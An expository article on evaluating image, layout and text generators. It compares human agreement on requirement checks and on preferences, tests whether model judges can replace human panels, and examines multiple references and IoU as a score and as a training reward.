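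People can prefer one system's pictures for their looks and another's for their fit with the prompt. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) tests StruPO, a program that rewrites prompts for image generators. Fifteen people compared its pictures with those of rival programs, judging looks and fit with the original prompt separately. On 2,000 captions from COCO, StruPO beat VisualPrompter on looks for 71% of the captions and lost for 15%. On fit with the caption, it won for 31% and lost for 36%. If the judges had only said which picture they preferred, StruPO would probably have looked like the clear winner, even though its pictures followed the captions slightly less well.

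### A protocol for checking requirements

Before an output can be checked, someone has to split the input into separate requirements that a judge can mark as met or unmet by looking at the output. This list needs checking too, since it could demand something the input left open. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three people audit the 4,830 requirements, mostly drafted by a language model, in their test of text-to-image models. A majority of the three found 99.1% of the requirements sound. The rest could be read strictly or loosely, so Wang and colleagues reworded them.

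Yes-or-no answers also avoid the problem that people use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%.

The judges should see the input, the list of constraints and the output, but not the generator's name, the other judges' answers or the reference. A judge who has just seen a reference with the dog on the left may mark down a dog on the right. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a benchmark for text-heavy pictures, told its raters not to penalise a picture for lacking details that appear in a reference image but not in the prompt. Hiding the reference is safer than asking people to ignore it. Outputs should also appear in random order, so that no generator benefits from always coming first or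 from following a weak competitor.

Several judges are necessary because small error rates add up across requirements. When Wang and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority of the other four, the answers matched 95% of the time. A judge who has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the other questions, would accept a valid output with five requirements only $0.95^5$ = 77% of the time. If five such judges made their errors independently and voted on each requirement, the panel would accept the output 99% of the time. In practice the benefit is smaller, because mistakes cluster on ambiguous requirements. A majority vote also produces a verdict when the judges split three to two, so a study should report how often they agreed.

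### Three agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer, and it can be high for uninteresting reasons. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember users' preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but two people who accept nearly everything would do so without reading the pairs. Researchers therefore correct for chance:

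$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and the two annotators get 0.

Cohen's kappa applies this formula to two judges and calculates $p_e$ from how often each judge gives each answer. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger panels by pooling all the judges' answers. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but also handles missing answers and graded scales, where a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

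### Agreement on requirements and on preferences

For their human baseline, Wang and colleagues drew 1,200 items, each with a picture, its prompt and one requirement. The items covered ten image models, English and Chinese, short and long prompts, and ten types of requirement in equal numbers. Five annotators answered every item without knowing which model made the picture.

On average, two annotators gave the same answer for 91% of items, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.74. Comparing each annotator with the other four gave an accuracy of 94.8% and an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78, excluding the 3% of cases where the other four were evenly split. Agreement was highest on style, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, and lowest on logical reasoning, with 0.63.

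*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) studied preference rather than constraint satisfaction. Language models produced four designs for each of 100 app screens, which gave 600 pairs of designs for the same screen. Twenty professional designers each chose the better design in every pair, making 12,000 comparisons. Two designers agreed 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

*PolyLayout* (Jiang, Atashgahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from IKEA that arranges furniture in a room. Five people compared its layouts with those of two other systems for the same 58 combinations of room and furniture. The layouts appeared in random order without the systems' names, and the five people chose the best or declared a tie.

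| Study | Question | Judges | Agreement between two judges | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Does the picture meet this requirement? | 5 | 91% | 0.74 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Peng and colleagues | Which screen is better? | 20 | 62% | 0.25 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which of three rooms is best? | 5 | about 58% | 0.26 (Fleiss' kappa) |

The 58% follows from the kappa and the share of votes that each system received.

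Vote totals can be useful even when agreement on single cases is low. PolyLayout received 177 of the 290 votes, and each of the five people chose it most often. Low agreement can also come from differences in taste rather than carelessness. Peng and colleagues trained models to predict designers' choices, and a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer better than a model trained on everyone's, even though the second model had 20 times as much data. The designers therefore had stable but different tastes. When 13 of them explained their choices on the most contested pairs, they disagreed about whether screens should be light or dark and whether a screen should have few or many options.

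### Does the contrast survive a fairer comparison?

The studies in the table differ in more than the question they asked people. Wang and colleagues tested image models that ranged from weak to strong, and people accepted 61% to 94% of the items, depending on the model. Peng and colleagues compared designs from two strong language models, so many pairs may have been nearly equal, but they didn't allow ties. A fairer test would ask the same people both questions about the same outputs.

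*LogiStory* (2026) measured how well people agree when they judge stories told in several pictures. Thirty people rated eight systems, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for whether the events followed from one another, 0.78 for whether the characters and objects stayed the same, 0.70 for readability, and 0.60 for aesthetic appeal. On a subset of four systems whose pictures differed more, the values rose to 0.94, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.86. Agreement on aesthetic appeal rose most and was no longer the lowest, so much of the earlier disagreement about it came from pictures that looked similar.

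In the StruPO study, the contrast between agreement on looks and agreement on fit with the prompt almost disappears. When 15 people compared pairs of pictures for 2,000 user-written prompts, Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 for looks and 0.43 for fit. But they judged fit by choosing the picture that matched the whole prompt better, not by checking each requirement separately. If both pictures show everything in the prompt, people have little basis for that choice.

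Vague questions about requirements can produce even less agreement than questions about taste. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), paid online workers rated how well pictures matched their captions, and alpha was only 0.07. Answer options that described the degree of match in more detail raised it to 0.26, about the same as for the designers' preferences. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) also found that people agreed more when the questions were finer-grained. Some prompts, such as "a futuristic sculpture", remained hard to judge because people differ on what looks futuristic.

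A checklist can help with preferences too. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared pairs of working web pages that language models had built for the same request. Without a checklist, the experts agreed on 65% of 100 pairs. With a list of yes-or-no tests for each request, two annotators agreed on 92% of 50 pairs. Excluding ties, agreement was 91.3% without the list and 95.5% with it, so the list mainly helped people agree on when two pages were equally good. These are raw agreement rates on different samples, but a gain of 27 points is too large to be due to sampling chance.

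The contrast between requirements and preferences is therefore real but smaller than the table suggests. People agree on specific questions but not on overall comparisons of similar outputs, even when they are comparing how well the outputs follow the prompt. Human checks of constraint satisfaction can be trusted to the extent that they consist of specific questions.

### One label for the whole layout

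In *Uni-Layout*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected less specific judgements on a much larger scale. Their dataset, Layout-HF100k, contains 100,000 layouts for posters and document pages, all from their own generator. Annotators with more than five years of experience in graphic design labelled each layout as qualified or unqualified, using written guidelines and examples. A separate team checked every label. Senior auditors then re-examined at least 10% of each batch and returned the batch if fewer than 98% of the labels were right.

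The 98% in Lu and colleagues' study measures how consistently the annotators applied the guidelines. We can't compare it with the 91% agreement between independent annotators in Wang and colleagues' study, because Lu and colleagues retrained annotators on common mistakes and had faulty batches redone.

The label also mixes requirements with taste. A layout could fail because its text was unreadable, which is a fault in almost any poster, or because its elements were poorly arranged, which depends partly on the rater. The parse-then-place user study may have had the same problem.

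Lu and colleagues then trained a vision-language model on 96,000 of the labels to predict whether a layout would pass. On the other 4,000, about half of which had passed, it was right 85.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was right 61.6% of the time with the same instructions but no training on the labels. The same annotators labelled the training and test layouts, so the trained model's accuracy shows how well it reproduces their standard, including their tastes.

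The evidence suggests that the generator didn't learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, even though the evaluator was used to train it. People passed 67.4% of the trained generator's layouts, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier specialised models and 56.9% for GPT-4o. The evaluator's average score exceeded the human pass rate by 2.8 points for the trained generator and 3.2 points for the earlier models.

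These results are another example of a well-liked generator with low overlap. On document pages, the trained generator had a maximum IoU of 0.16, against 0.35 for the best specialised model. But the pass rates are averages over four kinds of layout task, so they don't show which model people preferred for documents alone.

### Can a model stand in for the judges?

Human panels are slow, so many benchmarks use a vision-language model as the judge. Wang and colleagues gave the 1,200 items to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the human majority 86% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. The majority had accepted 992 of the items, so even a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with it 83% of the time.

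Gemini also had a higher error rate on items that the majority had rejected. It accepted 73 of those 208 items (35%), while it rejected 95 of the 992 that the majority had accepted (10%). The newer GPT-5.6 was only slightly better, with 87% accuracy and a kappa of 0.56. Gemini's errors largely cancelled out in the totals, and its ranking of the ten image models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. A model judge can therefore be good enough to compare generators but too unreliable to decide whether a particular picture is valid.

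Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade each furnished room from 1 to 4. On 72% of the 58 combinations, the highest-graded room was the one the five people collectively preferred. Jiang and colleagues compare this with the one third expected by chance, but that is a weak baseline. PolyLayout received 61% of the votes, so always choosing PolyLayout would probably have matched the panel at least 60% of the time.

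A model can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the model judge matched 72.4% of the human preferences, while two people agreed on only 59.1% of the pairs that both had seen. The 72.4% excludes cases where the person declared a tie, which may explain part of the difference. But a judge that always picks the output most people prefer has an advantage even without that exclusion. If 75% of people prefer one of two outputs, this judge agrees with 75% of people, while two random people agree only 62.5% of the time.

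Model judges can also mark down valid alternatives, just as overlap with a reference does. The best model judge that Li and colleagues tested agreed with the final human labels on 70% of the pairs of web pages, compared with 85% for a person. The models fell short partly because they often failed to recognise that two pages did the same thing in different ways.

How closely a model judge agrees with people also depends heavily on the model. In *GenPuzzle*, Zhao, Song and Wang (2026) had image models draw solutions to puzzles, some of which have several correct answers. The judges received one stored solution and instructions to accept valid alternatives. They compared three model judges' scores with human scores, averaged over each combination of image model and puzzle type. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 5.7 points on average, GPT-5.5 by 9.4 and Qwen3-VL by 23.6, mostly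 because it was too generous. Gemini ranked the three image models in the same order as people did. Zhao and colleagues still recommend that people review ambiguous pictures.

### What people miss

Reliable human judgement takes many answers. Wang and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,200 items to see how many they needed to rank ten image models. With 100 to 200 items, the ranking's average correlation with the full human ranking was only 0.59 to 0.73. Reaching 0.90 to 0.93 took 600 to 800 items, or 3,000 to 4,000 answers from a panel of five. A new model needs a new round of judging, whereas an automatic checker can be run again. Smaller studies often use fewer judges, and with only one per description, as the parse-then-place study apparently had, agreement between judges can't be measured.

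Working quickly can also lead people to judge more by appearance. Peng and colleagues planned about 90 minutes for each designer's 600 comparisons, or nine seconds per pair, which is enough time to form a preference but not to check a list of requirements.

Faults that don't show on the screen can escape even careful judges. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) compared ten tools that build websites and apps from descriptions. They hid the tools' names, randomised which design appeared on the left and made the judges view each page in full. The judges, 194 professionals, answered "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" in 4,075 comparisons.

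Ten of the 30 descriptions asked for apps that save data, but the benchmark deliberately covers only visual quality, not loading time, accessibility or code. An app with an attractive booking form that loses every booking could therefore win. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by having people use the running pages and including tests of how the pages behave. This takes longer, and people still find only the faults they think to test for.

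Judging outputs one at a time also gives no information about diversity, and comparing them in pairs can penalise it. Suppose 55% of people prefer a dark version of a screen and 45% a light one. One generator always makes the dark version, and another makes each version half the time. When both make the dark version, each wins half the comparisons. When the second makes the light version, the first wins 55%. Overall, the generator that never varies wins 52.5%, for the same reason that overlap scores reward repetition.

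Yes-or-no checks of the requirements avoid this bias because both versions pass, but these checks don't reward variety. To judge variety, people need to see several outputs for the same input together.

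## Do more references solve the problem, and where is overlap the right measure?

If a benchmark stores several references for each input, a correct output has more chances to match one. The references can also be reused for every new model, unlike a human panel's judgements.

### The closest of several references

The usual way to use several references is to compare the output with each one and keep the best result. Gupta and colleagues scored chatbots this way in 2019. If $d(y,r)$ is the similarity between an output $y$ and a reference $r$, the score against a set of references $R$ is

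$$\max_{r\in R} d(y,r)$$

Suppose an input has $K$ equally likely valid outputs that don't overlap, and the benchmark stores $m$ of them as references. A correct output matches a reference with probability $m/K$ and otherwise scores 0, so its expected score is $m/K$, which is the earlier $1/K$ when there is one reference. For the eight arrangements of the dog and the cat, four references raise a perfect generator's expected score from 0.125 to 0.5. Every correct layout scores 1 only if the benchmark stores all eight, and each further two-way choice that the caption leaves open doubles the number of references needed.

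In practice it takes more than eight, because people who write references independently repeat one another. With $n$ independent references, the expected score is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^n$$

For $K=8$, four references give 0.41 and eight give 0.66, and it takes 18 to get above 0.9.

The same formula applies to a generator that gets $n$ tries at one reference, but extra references, unlike extra tries, don't make up for wrong layouts. A wrong layout matches none of the references, so a generator that is right half the time can't score above 0.5, however many references there are. Extra references also help distinguish a correct layout from a box that covers two answers. If the benchmark stores both the layout with the dog on the left and the swapped layout, a correct layout scores 1 and the covering box still scores 0.5.

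Adding references also reduces the advantage of always producing the most common output, though slowly. When 60% of photographers put the dog on the left, a generator that always does so scores 0.08 higher against one reference than a generator that matches the photographers' frequencies. The gap is still 0.08 with two independent references (0.84 against 0.76) and falls to 0.002 with ten.

Even with a complete set of references, a generator can get full marks by repeating one valid layout. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second score, which takes each reference, finds the generator's most similar output, and averages the similarities. If the references have the dog on either side, a generator that always puts it on the left gets 0.5 and one that produces both layouts gets 1. Like best-of-k scoring, this score doesn't penalize bad outputs, so it is useful only alongside the first score.

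### The closest reference or the average?

Averaging over the references cancels their benefit. A correct output still matches one of the $m$ references with probability $m/K$, but the match now contributes only $1/m$, so the expected score is $1/K$, the same as with a single reference.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench*, average over several references. They test AI agents on contest problems that ask for a mathematical model of a real situation, and compare the agents' figures with those in all the available award-winning papers, between 1 and 18 per problem. For a problem about momentum in tennis, 10 of 11 papers concluded that the data support momentum and one concluded that they don't. An agent scores 0.909 if it agrees with the ten and 0.091 if it agrees with the one. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to which valid statistical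 test the agent chose, and they leave such problems out of their headline ranking.

Scoring against the closest reference would have given both answers full marks. That is right for layouts, where two different answers can both be correct. It is less clearly right for tennis, because if momentum is a matter of fact, at most one conclusion is true, and the average score at least reflects which one most of the experts reached.

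Scoring against the closest reference also makes a single bad reference more harmful, since an output that copies it gets full marks. Wu and colleagues found that their reference for a problem about a dragon dance was physically impossible, while the models they tested were right. They now check every answer for feasibility separately and give 0 to those that fail, even if they match a reference.

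### What would a person score?

The references can also show how high a score it is fair to expect. An evaluator can score each reference against the others, as if a generator had produced it, and average the results.

A score of 0.2 could come from a poor generator or a perfect one, and scoring people's layouts against each other helps tell which. If a caption has $K$ equally likely valid layouts, one person's layout has an expected score of $1/K$ against another's. A generator that produces a valid layout a share $q$ of the time has an expected score of $q/K$. Dividing the generator's score by the human score gives $q$ without knowing $K$. The 869 COCO photographs with the labels person, sea and surfboard would allow this calculation for layouts.

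A fair comparison between a generator and people uses the same number of references for both. With five independent references and $K=8$, each person's layout is compared with the other four and scores 0.41 on average. A perfect generator compared with all five scores 0.49, so it seems to beat people. Scoring the generator against four references at a time, leaving out each one in turn, removes the difference.

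*References Matter* (2025) applies the method to summaries, using three collections with 4 to 11 human summaries of each text. The score was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Human summaries scored 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100 against the other human summaries of the same text. A summariser that scores 28 may therefore match the human summaries as closely as another person's summary would.

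A generator can exceed the human score without being better than people. Human references vary, so a generator that always gives the safest answer can outscore a typical person. References can also be worse than the outputs. In *References Matter*, three raters scored summaries for coherence, averaging 4.75 out of 5 for those by the language model Claude 3.5 and 4.54 for human-written ones.

### What changed when researchers added references

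Gupta and colleagues had online workers write four more replies for each of 6,740 points in test conversations. In a sample, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the original ones. Gupta and colleagues then compared 11 automatic scores with human ratings of 500 replies. Going from one reference to five improved the rank correlation for all 11. It rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU with sequences of up to two words, and from 0.19 to 0.28 for the best score. Even 0.28 is weak, which fits the later finding by Chitale and colleagues that human replies to the same message differ almost as much as replies to unrelated ones.

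Some tasks have fewer valid answers. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), four physicians reviewed alternative answers to 100 questions about patients' records. They accepted at least one reading besides the stored one for 87 of the questions. The average was 3.18 valid readings per question, which is a rare direct estimate of $K$. Scoring the same model responses against all the accepted answers gave significantly different results from scoring them against one, and the researchers concluded that a single reference can substantially understate a model's performance. Three or four references per question would cover most of the readings that the physicians accepted.

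For science problems with several solutions, *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* compares a model's working with each stored solution and reports the best match. Experts kept an alternative only if it followed a different line of reasoning, because a paraphrase would add little. The same working often scored very differently against different solutions. But only 72 of the 283 problems have a second solution, and 14 of those have a third.

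More references don't help if they all share a feature that a correct output doesn't need. All the stored solutions mix text with drawings, so a model that reasons only in text earns no points for the drawn steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38.3% of the problems with a written answer and scored 38.1 out of 100 for its working. Bagel, an open model that can draw, solved 4.8% but scored 47.4 for its working. This penalty is deliberate, since the benchmark is meant to reward visual reasoning, but a correct solution in words alone would lose points however many illustrated solutions the experts added.

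*References Matter* also tested whether the choice of references changes which system comes first. It ranked the systems 100 times, each time using a random selection of the human summaries of each text as references. With one reference per text, BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Two research groups with different but equally good references could therefore have reached opposite conclusions.

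More references made the rankings more stable. On the collection with the most systems, ROUGE scored against the closest reference needed 5 to 10 references to be as stable as BERTScore, which compares meanings, was with a single reference. Scoring against the closest reference is fairer to an unusual summary, but it gave less stable rankings than averaging ROUGE over all the references.

Steadier rankings aren't necessarily more accurate. For 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, overlap scores agreed better with human ratings as the number of references increased. For four language models from 2024, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered agreement, which was already weak. When most summaries are good, closeness to a human summary is not much help in identifying the best one.

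A language model judge also needs fewer references, because it can use one as an example of a good answer instead of measuring overlap with it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave 11 open models a reference answer when they judged texts. Average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Their accuracy was also 81.4% with one reference, and letting them vote with five different references raised it only to 82.3%.

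### When the user supplies the boxes

Extra references are unnecessary if the input determines the answer, as in the request that gave coordinates for the dog and the cat. Some image generators take a caption and a box for each object. IoU between the requested box and the drawn object then measures how well the generator followed the request.

*7Bench* (Izzo, Parolari and colleagues, 2025) contains 224 such requests, 32 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, including small boxes, overlapping boxes and colours. An object detector looks for each requested object in the picture, and the program takes the most confident detection with the right label. It then computes that detection's IoU with the requested box and finds the share of objects whose IoU is above each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The final score is the area under the curve of these shares. If the thresholds covered the full range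 from 0 to 1, this area would equal the mean IoU.

Four open generators scored between about 0.05 and 0.5, depending on the kind of request. They did worst on small boxes, partly because the same shift lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. As in GenEval, the detector's mistakes also affect the score.

*OverLayBench* (2025) focuses on overlapping boxes. It measures difficulty by adding up the IoUs between pairs of requested boxes, giving more weight to pairs with similar descriptions, such as two dogs. Besides mean IoU, it reports the IoU within the regions where the requested boxes overlap and a success rate for individual objects. The table shows four of the nine generators, with values in percent.

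| Generator | Mean IoU, simple requests | Mean IoU, complex requests | Overlap-region IoU, complex requests | Object success rate, complex requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIGEN | 60.5 | 50.8 | 23.9 | 41.7 |
| InstanceDiffusion | 71.2 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 66.0 |
| CreatiLayout (FLUX) | 71.2 | 54.5 | 29.0 | 69.7 |
| DreamRenderer | 67.6 | 52.5 | 26.1 | 77.9 |

On complex requests, the four generators' mean IoUs are within 4 points of one another, but their object success rates range from 42% to 78%. IoU is a fair measure of where the objects are, but it doesn't establish that each box contains what the user asked for.

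### Does mean IoU still rank generators correctly?

Mean IoU is unfair to single outputs when the caption leaves the positions open, but Chen and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5's layouts in 2023, still defended it as a reliable way to compare generators. They are right if the generators differ only in how often their outputs are valid, because dividing every score by the same $K$ doesn't change the ranking.

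The better generator scores higher only on average, though, and dividing by $K$ makes the difference harder to detect. Suppose one generator is right 80% of the time and another 90%, on captions with eight valid arrangements. Their expected scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and the test needs about 4,900 captions for this gap to be twice its standard error. With a perfect checker, the gap is 10 percentage points and the test needs about 100 captions.

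Adding more captions reduces the noise in a score but not its bias, so if the generators differ in diversity, the ranking can be wrong however many captions there are. For example, the generator that always puts the car in the middle of the road scores higher than the perfect sampler on every sufficiently large test. Adding more references per caption reduces the bias, as in the 60/40 example.

Overlap scores can also rank generators wrongly when the generators are good at different captions. Suppose half the captions have one valid layout and half have eight. The first generator is always right on the captions with one layout and right half the time on the others, so it scores 1 and 0.0625, or 0.53 on average. The second is right half the time on the captions with one layout and always right on the others, so it scores 0.5 and 0.125, or 0.31 on average. Both are right 75% of the time. An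 average over mixed captions mostly reflects performance on the captions with few valid layouts, so an evaluation should at least report the two kinds separately.

### IoU as a training reward

Developers also use overlap to train layout models. In *LLMs as Layout Designers*, Li, Petrangeli and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to place text, logos and other elements on posters. The model proposes several layouts, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward gives a weight of 0.1 to correct output format, 0.8 to formulas for layout quality, such as few collisions and even spacing, and 0.1 to IoU with a human designer's layout. They write that no single "gold standard" exists for a layout, and that they kept IoU's weight low to promote diversity.

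They include IoU at all because they believe that human layouts implicitly contain principles of balance, proportion and functional grouping. The quality formulas are crude, which supports this argument. The alignment formula gives its best score when every element is centred on the canvas, which no designer would want, so the collision formula has to push the elements apart. A human layout already balances these aims, along with others that nobody has written down.

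Some experimental evidence also supports imitation. Posters often have an underlay, a coloured shape that belongs behind text. On one of the two test collections, the real posters scored 0.997 out of 1 for placing underlays correctly. PosterLlama, a model trained to imitate human layouts, scored 0.9998. Li and colleagues' model, which used a formula that rewarded correct underlays, scored 0.77. But PosterLlama also takes the background image as input and had more training data, so imitation may explain only part of its lead.

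A low weight on IoU weakens the pull towards a single answer without removing it. If two layouts are equally good by the other formulas, the IoU term determines which one training favours, however small its weight. The penalty for moving too far from the original model preserves diversity. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each layout by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward, and rescales. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the original model puts the dog on the left 60% of the time, as the photographers do. The expected IoU is then 0.6 for the left and 0.4 for the right. Training raises the share on the left to 65% with a weight of 0.1 on IoU, and to 88% with a weight of 0.8.

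Li, Petrangeli and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Policies*, compared four sets of weights. The version with 0.8 on quality did best, and the version with 0.8 on IoU did worse, which they attribute to too little attention to geometric constraints. But they judged the results by collisions, alignment, spacing and distribution, which the quality formulas also reward, so a model trained on those formulas should do better on them. Human ratings of the layouts, or several layouts for the same poster, would show more about how IoU helps and hurts.

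Another approach is to use overlap first and drop it later. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PosterCopilot*, trained their poster model in three stages. It first learned from human designs whose boxes had small random shifts, so that it wouldn't memorise exact coordinates. The second stage used a reward based on IoU with the human design, along with rewards for keeping each element's size and proportions. The reward for position was

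$$\mathrm{IoU}-\frac{\rho^2}{c^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes and $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest box that contains both. The second term guides the model even when the boxes don't touch, where IoU is always 0. It also makes the reward harsher on valid alternatives. In the layout with the dog and the cat swapped, each box would get −0.24 instead of 0.

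Wei and colleagues point out that the human design is only one of many good ones, so in the third stage they replaced the overlap reward with a model's rating of the finished poster's appearance.

| After stage | IoU (higher is better) | Layer-order errors (lower is better) | Distortion of proportions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learning from human designs | 0.311 | 3.38 | 0.699 |
| 2, overlap reward | 0.347 | 1.72 | 0.061 |
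| 3, appearance reward | 0.342 | 0.56 | 0.045 |

The overlap stage removed most of the distortion, so imitation taught the model something useful. In the third stage, IoU got slightly worse while both kinds of error kept falling, so a developer who watched only IoU would have stopped after the second stage. People preferred the finished system to each of its competitors in more than 74% of comparisons on average, but these comparisons don't isolate the third stage's contribution.
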